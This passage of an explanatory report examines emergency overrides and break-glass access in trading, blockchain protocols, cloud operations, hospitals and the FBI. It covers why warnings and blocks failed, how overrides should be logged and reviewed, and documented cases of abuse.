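The loss would probably have been far larger if the system had sent everything to the market at once. The trader had chosen to split each order into small pieces spread over the day, so the system sold about $100 million a minute. As with the delayed emergency credential, the slow pace gave someone time to notice. At 09:07, while checking a colleague's booking on another screen, the trader saw a large and growing position in European shares and went back to find the error.

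#### Why the warnings failed

The FCA criticised Citigroup for letting traders override warnings without scrolling through them, but compulsory scrolling might not have helped much. Reading 711 messages at two seconds a line would take about 24 minutes, and most people would scroll to the bottom and click. A shorter message might not have been enough either, since the trader also accepted the second window, which showed a single total more than 3,000 times the intended amount.

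Familiarity was probably part of the reason, because people who often dismiss a warning for harmless reasons get used to dismissing it. After an earlier mistake in November 2020, a trader had told the firm that the warning window often appeared because of problems with market data and price limits. The only soft block on the value of the whole basket, set at $100 million, was also useless that morning. Because of the missing data, it showed only a message, at the bottom of the list, that the system couldn't find the value.

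#### Why the hard blocks stopped only part of it

The hard blocks worked as designed, but they applied to each stock separately. The main block cancelled any order above $2 billion. The average order in the basket was worth about $1.3 billion, so most of the orders passed.

Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on the total value of a basket since 2013, and by 2022 its limit was $4 billion. The same block in London would have cancelled all 349 orders. It would still have allowed a basket nearly 70 times as large as the one the trader wanted, so it would rarely have delayed legitimate trades. Eleven days after the mistake, Citigroup added the block in London and cut the limit for a single order from $2 billion to $250 million.

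A hard block also depends on who can change the limit. If traders can raise it themselves, they can get past the block almost as easily as they can dismiss a warning. In a different Citigroup system, traders changed a limit about 985 times between January 2020 and February 2021, including 31 increases. They needed a committee's approval for this but didn't know it.

The desk responsible for another limit had loosened it. This automatic control suspended trading in a stock if its price moved too far after the order arrived. In March 2020, the desk raised the threshold from 5% to 15% because the pandemic had made markets volatile. Nobody reviewed the change until after the mistake two years later. The FCA found that the old threshold would have suspended more of the orders.

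#### Why nobody else stopped it

Once the control had suspended a stock, trading could not resume until a desk separate from the trader released it. The control could stop trading but not restart it. This is a good division of labour if the second desk understands what it is looking at.

The team that normally watched these orders was on leave that morning and had handed over to a desk that mainly served outside clients. That desk received 284 alerts about unusually large orders but didn't escalate them. Its staff were busy answering clients' questions about the falling market and didn't realise that Citigroup was selling. A second monitoring team used software that filtered out all but eight of the alerts about the basket. That team sent an email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the orders.

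Citigroup had also learned from a 2020 internal audit that nobody was monitoring whether traders had good reasons for overriding soft blocks in the order-entry system involved in the 2022 mistake.

A better arrangement would probably have three levels. Traders could dismiss a warning for a somewhat unusual order, a colleague would have to approve a very large one, and the system would refuse any order larger than a plausible trade. The colleague should review the order independently, because someone who looks only at a field displaying 58 million would make the same mistake. Brokers also need a quick way to cancel orders. British rules require firms that trade by algorithm to have an emergency function that cancels all unexecuted orders immediately, yet the Citigroup trader needed several attempts to cancel the basket.

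### Emergency groups in blockchain finance

Some financial services, called protocols, run as programs on a blockchain and let people lend, borrow and trade digital tokens without a bank. In many protocols, holders of a special token vote on changes to the program, and an approved change takes effect only after a waiting period. The wait gives users time to object or withdraw their money, but a thief can empty a protocol in minutes, so many protocols let a small group act without a vote.

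*Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) classifies these emergency powers by who can use them and how much they affect. It covers 705 incidents from 2016 to 2026 and examines 52 interventions closely. A few keyholders typically contained an attack in about 30 minutes, an appointed council took 60 to 90 minutes, and a general vote took days or weeks.

Councils were slower than keyholders but had a higher average success rate, 54% against 38%. This is weak evidence that councils do better, because they handled only nine cases and may have faced different attacks. The five cases decided by a vote averaged 88%, but that figure mainly reflects money recovered after someone else had contained the attack.

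Elem and Talmon express the choice as a formula much like the decision rule from the payments example. For each possible attack, they multiply its probability by the damage it would cause, and then add the results:

expected cost = standing cost of the power + sum over attacks of [chance of attack × (time to stop it × loss per minute + disruption from stopping it)]

The standing cost covers the loss of trust from giving anyone such a power, even if nobody uses it. Suppose a protocol has a 5% annual chance of an attack that drains $200,000 a minute. Keyholders who stop it in 30 minutes limit the loss to $6 million, or $300,000 a year on average. A council that takes 75 minutes limits it to $15 million, or $750,000 a year. If the disruption is the same, the keyholders are the better choice as long as their power adds less than $450,000 a year to the standing cost.

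The formula assumes that losses continue at a steady rate. If the protocol holds only $5 million, the thief has taken all of it after 25 minutes, before either group can respond. Some attacks finish within a single transaction, too fast for any person to stop. Elem and Talmon also acknowledge that nobody can measure the standing cost with much confidence.

#### Guardians that can only pause

A pause guardian can only halt activity. At Liqwid, a lending protocol, a proposal in March 2024 gave the core team a "kill switch" that needs one signature and can halt its markets within 5 to 15 minutes if they receive wrong prices. A separate Pause Guardian needs four signatures. Guardians at Aave, also a lending protocol, can pause one market or the whole protocol. The emergency group at Curve, an exchange, has narrower powers. It can stop the issue of new tokens or pause a particular reserve, but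 it can't freeze deposits or withdrawals.

Someone who steals the Liqwid team's key can use the kill switch to interrupt the market but not to take anyone's deposits, so one signature may be enough to authorize it. The interruption may still be expensive, for example if borrowers can't add funds before their loans fall due.

An emergency pause works only if the guardian still has the power to use it and it blocks the thief's method. Balancer, another exchange, let the emergency pause on some of its pools expire after a fixed time, so that users could eventually trust that nobody would interfere. When a thief attacked in November 2025, the team could pause the newer pools but not some of the older ones. On the Sonic network, the operators froze the suspected thief's addresses within two hours of the same attack. The freeze blocked direct transfers, but the thief had another way to authorise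 transfers from a different address, and 78.5% of the money there was lost.

#### Councils that can change code or move money

*Systematizing DAO Governance* (2026), a study of organisations run by token holders, warns against equating a narrow power to pause a program with an unrestricted power to upgrade it. Anyone who can replace the code can usually change who owns what. The group that holds this power can use it to recover stolen money, which a pause can't do, but the group, or anyone who takes control of it, could also take honest users' money. In 2022, for example, an attacker robbed the Beanstalk protocol through its emergency route.

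StakeWise used such a power after the Balancer theft. Its emergency group of seven parties, including the core team, recovered $20.7 million by destroying tokens in the thief's wallet and creating replacements under the protocol's control. The team then started a vote to give up the power, accepting that it might not be able to recover stolen funds this way again.

On the Sui network in May 2025, the computers that process transactions blocked transfers of $162 million stolen from an exchange called Cetus. The freeze needed no general vote, but moving the money required one. Participants holding 90.9% of the voting power approved the recovery, and the money went to a wallet that needed four of six signatures.

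| Emergency power | Agreement needed | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Liqwid kill switch | 1 signature | Halt the markets |
| Liqwid Pause Guardian | 4 signatures | Pause the protocol |
| Sui recovery, 2025 | A network-wide vote, then 4 of 6 signatures | Move frozen money, then distribute it |
| Arbitrum Security Council | 9 of 12 members | Change the network's code, and so move money |

The last threshold, nine of twelve, comes from the 2023 constitution of Arbitrum, a network that processes transactions more cheaply than Ethereum, the blockchain it relies on. Requiring nine approvals makes an attack harder, but it also makes it harder to act quickly. If each member has a 0.6 chance of answering within the hour, as on the payments company's bad night, at least nine will answer in time only about 23% of the time. If each has a 0.9 chance, that rises to 97%.

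### The Arbitrum freeze of October 2026

In autumn 2026, thieves stole $6.43 billion from Binance, a large cryptocurrency exchange. Basis Desk's *Tether, Circle, Arbitrum Freeze 44% of Stolen Binance Funds* (2026) reports that three organisations froze about 44% of it. Tether and Circle, which issue digital dollars, can block individual addresses themselves and began doing so within an hour. Arbitrum's council froze much less, about $30 million, but used a more powerful method.

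Normally, a transfer from an address must be signed with its secret key. On 30 October, the council temporarily changed an Ethereum program that passes instructions to Arbitrum. Basis Desk's *Arbitrum Council Freezes Binance Exploit Funds* (2026) reports that the change let the council submit transfers from the thief's address without a signature. The council moved 8,426 ether and about 74.6 million of Arbitrum's own ARB tokens to an address where nobody could spend them, then restored the program. The Taiwanese report *幣安提案Arbitrum DAO 取回遭凍結8,426枚ETH與ARB* (品傳媒, 2026) adds that the action didn't affect other users' money.

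The council left token holders to vote on whether to return the money. Binance asked for it on 5 November and expected the process to take about 49 days, including a week of discussion, a preliminary vote, a two-week binding vote and about 18 days of waiting and technical steps. By December, CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026) reported 160.6 million ARB in favour, above the required 150 million.

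Brooks (2026), in *Arbitrum's $30M Recovery Exposes Centralization Risks*, questioned how decentralised a network can be when a council has this much control over upgrades. Liberal TR Haber's *Arbitrum Council Uses Upgrade Powers to Transfer Funds Linked to Binance Exploit* (2026) also reported a debate over the council's power. The worry is that the method would work just as well on an honest user's address. A good use of the power doesn't remove this worry, because the next council might make a mistake or face government pressure.

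The vote only partly addresses this concern. It stops the council from deciding alone who gets the money, but the council takes the money from the address before the vote. An innocent owner might wait seven weeks to get it back. The limit on spending the frozen money also seems to depend on the council's rules and restraint, since members who changed the program once could presumably change it again.

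Council members can face legal claims over their decisions. Binance offered unlimited protection against such claims to the members, the Arbitrum Foundation, and Offchain Labs, the network's main developer. This makes it easier to return stolen money, but members might come to expect similar protection before they act, and a large exchange can offer it much more easily than an ordinary victim can.

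*Cardano's Voltaire Governance* (2026), a specification for another blockchain, still lists as open questions how to limit the scope and duration of an emergency committee's powers, how to revoke them, and how ordinary voters should later approve or reverse its actions. One cautious answer would be to let a council freeze an address but not empty it, and to make the freeze expire unless token holders vote to extend it. The freeze would have to last at least seven weeks unless the vote were faster than Arbitrum's current process.

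## What should be logged, and who should review it?

Cloud operators, hospitals and financial firms rely on later review to make up for the approval that an override skips. This review works only if the record is good enough to judge the override by and the reviewer has time to read it.

### What a useful record contains

Suppose the engineer on duty at the payments company used the emergency path to restore the previous day's settings. A colleague who slept through the outage should be able to reconstruct the repair from the record:

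| Part of the record | Example | What a reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Who acted | The engineer's own login, and the emergency credential they used | Whether this person was on duty |
| When | 03:12 to 03:31 | Whether the access ended with the repair |
| Which resource | The settings of the live database | Whether the fault was there |
| Each action | Replaced the current settings with the previous day's | Whether the actions fit the repair |
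| The claimed emergency | All payments failing, and only two of five approvers reached | Whether payments were failing and anyone tried the normal path |
| Structured justification | Incident 4471 | Whether that incident was already open and concerned this database |

A structured justification gives the reason as a reference that a computer can check. Barrett and colleagues describe how a Google support employee who looks at a customer's payment details can attach the number of that customer's support case. A program then checks that the details belong to the customer who opened the case. A typed sentence such as "customer asked for help", or the stock phrases in the Norwegian hospital logs, would be much harder to check.

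Hospitals can check drug withdrawals made by override against doctors' orders. Yale New Haven Health's *Safety Matters* advises clinicians who take a drug by override to link the withdrawal to the order afterwards where possible. A program can then list every withdrawal that still has no linked order.

A valid case or incident number doesn't prove that the access was proper. A curious employee could cite a real case while looking at more of the customer's data than the case requires. An engineer could also open an incident just to have a number to cite, so an incident opened by a customer or by monitoring software is better evidence. If the incident system is also down during an outage, the company should let the engineer act without a number and add one the next day.

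### Logging actions instead of sessions

Recording only that someone opened a powerful session is nearly useless. In 19 minutes with a command line on the live database, the engineer could have restored the settings or copied every customer's card details, and the log entry would be the same.

Recording typed commands is of limited help because a knowledgeable insider can easily evade it, for example by putting the commands in a file with a harmless name and running the file. A recording of the whole session is harder to evade but slow to review. Some programs keep redrawing the screen, so the reviewer has to replay the session to understand it, and one connection can carry several sessions whose records get mixed together.

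Barrett and colleagues prefer to give engineers small tools that each do one thing. If a tool can only install a settings file, and the log records the exact file, there is little doubt about what the engineer did. The company can't build a tool for every emergency, so engineers will sometimes still need an open session. Those sessions deserve the closest review, and if the same repair keeps requiring one, the company should build a tool for it.

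### Keeping the log out of reach

Keeping the logs on a separate system, as in AWS's design, protects them only if each entry arrives immediately and the person it describes can't change anything on that system. The separate system should also raise an alarm if entries stop arriving, because an intruder who can't edit the stored logs may try to block new ones.

Another protection is to include in each entry a hash of the previous entry, a short fingerprint calculated from its contents. If someone alters an old entry, its fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. A person who could rewrite the whole log could recalculate all the fingerprints, so someone else has to keep a recent one elsewhere.

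The log also has to be kept until someone reviews it. Microsoft tells customers to preserve the logs from Entra and other affected systems when an emergency account triggers an alert.

### Who should read it?

A reviewer has to understand the work and be willing to report a colleague. Few people are equally suited to both, and Google assigns different reviewers depending on the purpose of the review.

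A person's own team usually reviews their overrides for good practice, and might do so weekly at its regular meeting. Teammates know what the job requires, so they can notice when a colleague keeps using emergency access to open something that colleague probably doesn't need, even if each use is well disguised. Reviewing overrides together also puts some social pressure on people to use the safer tools and shows the team which tools are missing.

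A central team looks for intruders. An attacker may take over an account in one team and use it to reach another, leaving one or two odd actions in each team's log. Neither team may find these suspicious, but someone who sees both logs can connect them. The central team can also set tripwires, which are extra alarms that few employees know about. Barrett and colleagues suggest that the legal and personnel departments may need to help keep this monitoring within proper limits.

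Teammates may be friends with the person they review, and an outside auditor may want to be hired again. Barrett and colleagues also warn that audits can become rubber stamps if people don't value them. At the payments company, one of the three approvers who missed the call could review the repair in the morning, because that approver knows the database but took no part in the decision. The security team would receive its own copy of the record.

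### Reaching a verdict

After reviewers decide whether the use of an emergency account was a drill, a real emergency or misuse, Microsoft asks them to examine what the person did with the account and whether it fit the authorised purpose.

This second step matters even when the explanation is innocent. A thief who knows the date of a drill could sign in that day and hope that everyone assumes the alert is part of the drill. In a real outage, an engineer could restore the settings and then copy the customer list before signing out.

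Microsoft counts the use of a break-glass account as a real emergency only if no administrator could use their regular account. If an engineer uses one during an outage while their ordinary login still works, that is strictly misuse, although they may only have been in a hurry. A company should record such shortcuts separately from theft, because the remedy is usually to make the normal way of getting access faster or easier to find.

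### How much can reviewers read?

A company with two emergency sign-ins a year can investigate both thoroughly, but a large hospital or cloud operator may have far too many overrides to do the same. If an organisation has 2,000 overrides a day and each takes three minutes to review, reviewing them all takes 100 hours a day. That would require more than twelve people working eight-hour shifts, weekends included.

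Reviewing a random 2% means 40 overrides and two hours' work. If someone misuses access *n* times and each misuse has a probability *p* of being in the sample, the chance that at least one is in it is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If reviewers check a random 2% of overrides, someone who misuses the override ten times has an 18% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰) of having at least one misuse reviewed.

Choosing the sample more carefully makes misuse much easier to catch. Suppose a program flags the 200 most suspicious-looking overrides each day, such as those with no valid incident number, and the reviewers take their 40 from those. If all the misuse is among the 200, each case has a 20% chance of review, and the chance of catching the person at least once rises to 89% for the same two hours' work.

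The weakness is that nobody looks at the other 1,800. An employee who learns what the program looks for can avoid it, so it makes sense to keep some of the sample random:

| How reviewers choose 40 overrides a day | Chance that they review a given misuse | Chance of catching at least one of ten |
|---|---|---|
| At random from all 2,000 | 2% | 18% |
| All from the 200 most suspicious, if the misuse is there | 20% | 89% |
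| 30 from the 200 and 10 from the rest, if the misuse is in the 200 | 15% | 80% |
| 30 from the 200 and 10 from the rest, if the misuse is in the rest | 0.6% | 5% |

These figures assume that reviewers recognise misuse whenever they see it. If they recognise it only half the time, the 89% falls to 65%. A vague record therefore lowers the chance of detection as much as a smaller sample does.

Sampling is also a poor defence against someone who needs only one override. With a 20% sample, that person has an 80% chance of escaping review. An organisation should review every override that could do serious or irreversible harm. Reviewing 20 of these a day would take an hour at three minutes each.

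### Why most alarms are false

A program that flags suspicious overrides will usually be wrong, even if it is quite accurate, because misuse is rare. Suppose that two of the 2,000 daily overrides are misuse. The program catches 90% of misuse and wrongly flags 5% of proper overrides. On an average day, it raises:

- 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 correct alarms
- 1,998 × 0.05 = about 100 false alarms

About 98% of the alarms are false, so an alarm is a reason to review an override but far too little evidence to accuse anyone.

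The program is still useful for choosing the sample. If reviewers pick their 40 overrides at random from its 102 alarms, each misuse has about a 35% chance of review, compared with 2% if they sample from all overrides. But nearly all the alarms are harmless, and reviewers who get used to that, as Citigroup's trader did with warnings, will find it hard to read the fortieth as carefully as the first.

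Reducing false alarms helps more than catching the last 10% of misuse. If the program wrongly flagged only 0.5% of proper overrides, it would raise about 12 alarms a day, and roughly one in seven would be actual misuse. Structured justifications can reduce false alarms because they let the program clear many overrides by matching them to an incident or an order.

### Drug withdrawals without a patient's name

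Hospitals run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) show the risk of letting staff omit the most useful part of a record. *Pharmacy Automated Dispensing Cabinets Need Improved Monitoring for Accountability over High-Risk Medications* (2025), a national review by the VA's Office of Inspector General (OIG), followed an anonymous complaint that one hospital had lost track of more than 160,000 doses a year.

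The review covers "nonprofiled" drug cabinets, which are common in outpatient clinics and don't require a pharmacist to check the order first. These cabinets prompt for a patient's name but don't check it against a list of real patients, so staff can enter what the inspectors call generic information, such as the code "Floor Charge", the name of an operating room, or "John Doe".

National VA policy doesn't forbid this, even for controlled drugs such as morphine. The inspectors accepted that staff sometimes need to do it, for example when a delay would harm the patient, but staff also did it when the computer was slow to display a patient's name. The practice is similar to a break-glass override because it is an exception for urgent work and leaves a reviewer with the same difficulty afterwards, although the formal emergency override belongs to the cabinets that do wait for a pharmacist.

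For one brand of cabinet, the inspectors counted about 23,500 withdrawals of high-risk items under generic information between December 2023 and May 2024. They asked 39 hospitals to trace a sample of 148 of them. From this, they estimated that hospitals couldn't fully account for 10,900 of the withdrawals (46%, with a 90% confidence interval of 8,950 to 12,850 withdrawals).

That doesn't mean anyone stole 10,900 doses. About 8,700 of the withdrawals were propofol, a sedative that nurses often took out in bulk for the day's operations. Some hospitals could name every patient who received propofol that day but couldn't match a dose to a patient. In other cases, the paperwork showed a patient receiving the drug before anyone had taken it out of the cabinet. With records like these, a reviewer would have little chance of telling theft from poor record-keeping.

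The hospitals did much better with controlled drugs, tracing 39 of the 40 withdrawals in the sample. VA policy requires records that track these drugs from the cabinet to the patient or to disposal. A vague entry at the cabinet matters less if another record supplies the missing information.

#### Why reviews didn't happen

Of 137 sets of local rules, 121 had no procedure for monitoring withdrawals under generic information. Only one of the 16 hospitals with such a procedure could show that staff followed it. Eleven others had some evidence of monitoring, but not enough to show that it was consistent. When the inspectors asked another hospital for proof, its head of pharmacy found out that nobody was doing the reviews.

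One pharmacy supervisor tried to check the names, but separating invented names from real ones took so long that the short-staffed pharmacy could sometimes only spot-check them. Pharmacists also lacked authority over the nurses and doctors who used the cabinets. Fifteen hospitals banned generic information for controlled drugs on this brand of cabinet, but staff at ten of them still used generic information.

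One head of pharmacy who couldn't stop the practice took the problem to the hospital's leaders. The hospital connected the cabinets to its pharmacy system, so that patients' names appeared when they checked in. It also limited which drugs staff could take under generic information and monitored those withdrawals more closely. The share of withdrawals made under generic information fell from 30% to 4%. Nurses at one hospital said they often chose "Floor Charge" because it was at the top of the list, and another hospital reduced its use by moving it to the bottom.

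The inspectors couldn't make a national estimate for the other main brand of cabinet. Hospitals generally kept its data for only 90 days, and the inspectors couldn't reliably tell generic entries from those for real patients.

In March 2026, VA OIG closed its recommendation that national policy require routine monitoring. As of July, its recommendations to follow local rules and to include these withdrawals in controlled-drug inspections were still open.

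### Overrides that nobody matched to an order

The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, requires them to review whether overrides were appropriate, according to Drug Topics' *Toolkit to Evaluates Automated Dispensing Station Overrides*. Hospitals elsewhere have compared overrides with doctors' orders and published the results.

In June 2025, one unit of a hospital in Spain's Balearic Islands recorded 401 overrides among 6,845 drug withdrawals. Aguasca Adrover, Galindo San Segundo and colleagues report in *Analyzing override patterns in automated dispensing systems in a clinical unit* that in 199 cases, about half, no doctor ever prescribed the drug. They judged only 63 of the overrides justified, including 12 of the 22 for morphine and none of the 14 for omeprazole capsules, which reduce stomach acid.

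A computer could find those 199 cases by comparing two lists, and reviewers could then spend their time on the withdrawals that do have an order. Those still need review because an order doesn't prove that the patient couldn't wait for a pharmacist.

Managers who watch only the override rate can miss overrides that break the rules. *Analyzing override patterns in profiled automated dispensing cabinets* (Said, Joosub and colleagues, 2024) examined 664 overrides at a Saudi hospital from the last three months of 2022. The override rate was 1.9%, well below the hospital's 5% limit, but a third of the overrides had no doctor's order, and only three of the 664 met every requirement. Much of this may have been poor paperwork, since the study also found many unrecorded spoken orders. Without the paperwork, a reviewer can't distinguish those cases from a nurse taking drugs without permission.

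### Missing reviews in finance and government

Firefighter accounts have the same problem. *Putting Out Fires*, a trade-press article in SAPinsider, describes companies using them so often that weeks or months of unreviewed logs pile up. Public audits rarely discuss emergency accounts separately, but they often report on powerful accounts in general, which need much the same review.

US Treasury staff were supposed to review the powerful accounts on a financial reporting system every month. Treasury OIG's *Management Letter for the Audit of the Department of the Treasury* (2026) records that they didn't complete a review in the 2025 fiscal year until 25 September, five days before the year ended. An account that should have lost its access in October 2024 could have kept it for almost a year.

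The Treasury bureau that makes the government's payments took much longer to fix a similar problem. In fiscal 2019, auditors found that it wasn't reviewing the security logs of its payment database. Treasury OIG's *Management Letter for the Deficiencies in Internal Control over Cash Management Systems* (2026) lists that finding as closed in fiscal 2025. A related recommendation, to keep evidence of log reviews, was still partly open because the bureau had made its fix partway through the year and the auditors wanted to see whether it lasted. Without such evidence, an auditor can't tell whether a review took place. One VA head of pharmacy, for example, said that the reviews were done online but couldn't prove it.

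Reviewers sometimes have no complete list of changes to check. The Florida Auditor General (2026) found that a state agency had no process for confirming that every change to the IRIS database was authorised. The agency's managers said they had no software to list the changes. An auditor can still start from the approved requests and check that each resulting change was proper, but this can't reveal a change that nobody requested. To find one, the auditor has to start from a log of every change and check that each has a matching request. According to FedScoop, US Customs and Border Protection struggled even to identify which of its accounts were privileged.

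Audit trails still need review after excess access is removed. A Government of Canada follow-up audit found that a department had removed excessive rights in its SAP accounting software but hadn't reviewed the audit trails from the period of the change. New powerful accounts tend to appear during upgrades and reorganisations. iTnews' *NSW agencies found wanting in privileged access review* describes a staff member in New South Wales who created an unsanctioned account with full access to an agency's main finance system while working on a system upgrade. The agency took several months to disable the account.

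These failures often remain unfixed after an audit finds them. The Australian National Audit Office's *Interim Report on Key Financial Controls of Major Entities* includes 118 findings for 2024–25. About two-thirds concerned computer controls, including the monitoring of privileged users, and 78% of all findings dated from earlier years.

Regular review can improve the records. At Mount Sinai Beth Israel, a hospital in New York, a pharmacy team began checking controlled drugs every day, comparing what staff took from the cabinets with what they entered in patients' records. NADDI's *A daily audit of EHR and dispensing machines revealed documentation mistakes* reports that the share of transactions with a discrepancy fell from 33% to 13% in about four months. There was no comparison group, so other changes at the hospital may have contributed. Fewer discrepancies don't prove that fewer drugs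 went missing, but theft is harder to hide when the records contain fewer errors.

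## How has emergency access been abused?

Abuse is hard to count because reviews are missing, so most publicly known cases are those that became scandals. Some people read records out of curiosity, some claimed emergencies that didn't exist, and some posed as officials entitled to claim an emergency. Well-meant overuse is probably far more common but involves no prying or deception. For example, Norwegian secretaries opened records by exception to answer insurers.

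### Curious hospital staff

In January 2018, employees of the Haga hospital in The Hague looked at the medical record of a well-known patient, a reality television star according to DutchNews.nl's *Hospital fined €460,000 for privacy breaches after Barbie case* (2019). The hospital found that 197 employees had opened the record. It first judged that 100 of them had no right to, and later corrected this to 85. Both figures appear in Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot het opleggen van een bestuurlijke boete* (2019), the Dutch privacy regulator's decision to fine the hospital.

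Haga called its emergency path "breaking the glass". According to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Toegang tot digitale patiëntdossiers door medewerkers van het HagaZiekenhuis* (2019), an employee saw the emergency screen after looking up a patient who wasn't on their own department's lists, or after opening notes from a specialism they had no rights to. The screen showed a warning, and the employee could continue after giving a reason.

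Some of the 85 people may not have typed in a false reason. In April 2018 the hospital also discovered that many of its ordinary permissions were too broad, and anyone whose permissions covered this patient could have opened the record without seeing the warning. The figure of 85 doesn't separate these people from those who clicked through the emergency screen. Haga is therefore an uncertain example of break-glass abuse, though the snooping itself is clear.

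The hospital logged every opening of a record, including those through the emergency screen, but did not review the logs as its policy required. The policy was to check one patient's record every two months and to check emergency openings regularly. Between January and October 2018, the hospital checked one record on its own initiative, the celebrity's, and six more because patients or staff asked. No software raised an alarm when an unusual number of people opened the same record.

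These checks were slow because someone had to decide, line by line, whether each reader belonged to the patient's treatment team. The hospital estimated that the first stages took about eight hours, a third to a half of the whole job, so a full check took 16 to 24 hours. Even if Haga had followed its policy, it would have checked only six records a year. It had about 28,500 admissions in 2017, so that would have been about one check for every 4,750 admissions.

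The regulator fined Haga €460,000 for reviewing its logs too little and for weak login checks. Staff could sign in with only a username and password. Those who used their staff card and PIN could then sign in at any workstation for four hours with the card alone, so someone who borrowed a card could be logged under its owner's name. The regulator accepted Haga's plan to check every emergency opening each week, but considered checking six ordinary records a year far too little. According to Enforcement Tracker, a court reduced the fine to €350,000 in 2021.

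Haga told the regulator that it had investigated because so many people had opened the record. It reported the breach on 4 April 2018. According to a question put to the minister in the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, the hospital had reported the breach only after a television programme asked for an explanation. The minister replied that the possible violation was still under investigation.

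A celebrity's record is the easiest to protect in this way, because 197 readers stand out in a log, while a nurse who looks up a former husband adds only one line. Haga also had a procedure for hiding well-known patients under an alias, but that wouldn't help the former husband, who has no reason to ask for an alias and whose name the nurse already knows. To protect patients like him, a hospital has to check, preferably by computer, whether each person who opened a record was on the patient's treatment team.

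Later Dutch cases had similar causes. In November 2020, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2020) fined OLVG, an Amsterdam hospital, €440,000 for weak login checks and inadequate log review. Computable reports that working students and other staff had opened records they didn't need for their jobs. The regulator began investigating after a tip from a member of the public, media reports and two notifications from the hospital.

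A patient sued another hospital, Bravis, after an employee looked at the patient's record. The court held the hospital liable for the harm, in a ruling discussed in *Ziekenhuis aansprakelijk voor schade door onrechtmatige inzage medewerkster in patiëntendossier* (Oostveen and Rijsenbrij, 2023). In both cases the main weakness seems to have been poorly controlled ordinary access, and an emergency screen may have played no part. The Bravis ruling gives hospitals another financial reason to check their logs, but patients can only sue if they find out that someone looked.

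### The FBI's invented emergencies

FBI staff claimed emergencies in writing hundreds of times, often when there was none. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the bureau wanted telephone records quickly, which show who called whom and when, but not what the callers said.

In terrorism and espionage cases, the normal way to get telephone records was a national security letter, a written demand that didn't need a judge's approval. FBI policy required approval from four people: the agent's supervisor, an assistant head of the field office, the office's chief lawyer, and the head of the office, who signed the letter. In an emergency, the law also let a telephone company hand over records voluntarily if it reasonably believed that someone was in immediate danger of death or serious injury.

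FBI staff created another route, the "exigent letter", which met the requirements of neither existing route. In these letters, staff requested records "due to exigent circumstances" (urgent ones) and usually stated that the FBI had already submitted subpoenas to prosecutors, who would serve them as soon as possible. The company supplied the records straight away. When the New York office began using the letters in November 2002, they were placeholders for subpoenas that did follow. A new unit at headquarters began using them in 2003 and was much less careful about following up with subpoenas.

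The U.S. Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Use of National Security* (2007) counted at least 739 exigent letters from March 2003 to December 2005, covering about 3,000 telephone numbers. The office's fuller investigation, *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Use of Exigent Letters* (2010), identified 798 letters, 722 of them from a headquarters unit. That unit issued 70 letters in 2003 and 323 in 2004.

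The true total is probably higher. The FBI hadn't kept copies, so the inspectors had to get them from the telephone companies. One supervisor in New York remembered signing at least 50 or 60, but the inspectors could find only 19.

#### Were there real emergencies?

Some letters concerned serious terrorist threats. But Fine (2010) told Congress in *Statement of Glenn A. Fine, Inspector General, U.S. Department of Justice* that many were written when there was no emergency, and that in most cases nobody had sought the subpoenas they mentioned. The unit's first permanent chief told the inspectors that "exigent" covered fast-moving events that needed immediate attention, even if no life was threatened. That is a far looser test than the law's.

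One letter requested the telephone records of reporters at the *Washington Post* and the *New York Times* for a leak investigation. The agent on that case said he hadn't told his managers or the person who signed the letter that there was any emergency. The reporters' records stayed in an FBI database for more than three years.

After the 2007 report, the FBI looked for a legal basis for keeping the records it had obtained. Leaving out duplicates and numbers it examined separately, the exigent letters covered 2,222 telephone numbers:

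| Result of the FBI's search | Telephone numbers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Found a subpoena or other legal demand, issued before or after the request | 865 | 39% |
| Found none, but issued a new demand because the number was relevant to an open investigation | 765 | 34% |
| Judged that the request had met the legal test for an emergency | 57 | 3% |
| Found no basis for keeping the records and decided to delete them | 404 | 18% |
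| Found no records in its databases | 131 | 6% |

For 61% of the numbers, then, the FBI couldn't find the legal demand that should have accompanied or followed the request.

The 3% in the emergency row covers only requests for which the FBI had found no other basis. The FBI said that a substantial number of the other requests had also been genuine emergencies, but the inspectors thought that nobody could now reliably tell which ones, because the staff hadn't recorded their reasons. An agent who had used a letter during a real bomb threat might therefore have been unable to prove it.

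Some of the follow-up was also worthless as a check. In 2006, after the inspectors had begun asking questions, FBI officials signed 11 "blanket" national security letters to cover earlier requests, some more than three years old. The law didn't allow retroactive demands. An FBI training video from 2004 had shown a supervisor asking a field agent for a letter "to cover the books". These letters were meant only to complete the paperwork, whereas a reviewer of the kind Povey had in mind could have rejected a request.

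#### The approvers who joined the team

Under the emergency law, the telephone company could act as a second approver from outside the FBI, because it had to believe that there was a danger. But an exigent letter didn't describe the danger, so the company had nothing to judge.

From 2003, some of the companies' employees also worked at desks inside the FBI unit, where they had FBI email accounts and attended staff meetings. A senior FBI official compared the arrangement to "having the ATM in your living room". Although the employees were supposed to approve requests, they sometimes wrote the exigent letters themselves and passed them to FBI staff to sign. One had a shortcut on his computer for producing them. FBI staff often signed after they had received the records.

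Nobody at the FBI had to approve a letter before it went out. Three supervisors, who together signed 114 of the letters, said they had raised concerns with the unit's chief. Two of them recalled the chief assuring them that lawyers had approved the practice. The chief didn't remember these conversations and told the inspectors that he had never discussed the letters with a lawyer. An employee of one of the telephone companies had assured him about the practice.

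The FBI's lawyers learned of the letters in late 2004 but didn't stop them, and later approved their continued use with revised wording. The practice came to light because Congress had ordered the inspector general to review national security letters. The FBI banned exigent letters in March 2007, when the inspector general's first report came out, and later moved the companies' employees out of its offices. Prosecutors declined to charge anyone. Many signers seem to have believed they were using an approved tool to prevent another attack, which makes this a different kind of abuse from reading a celebrity's medical record. But the letters' statements about subpoenas were false, and some signers knew it.

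### Forged requests in the name of police

Police can use an emergency data request to ask a company for customer data urgently. According to the FBI's *Easy Access to Information for Conducting Fraudulent Emergency Data Requests* (2024), these requests bypass additional reviews of their legitimacy. Skipping these reviews helps when a child is missing, but it also attracts criminals who want someone's address or telephone number.

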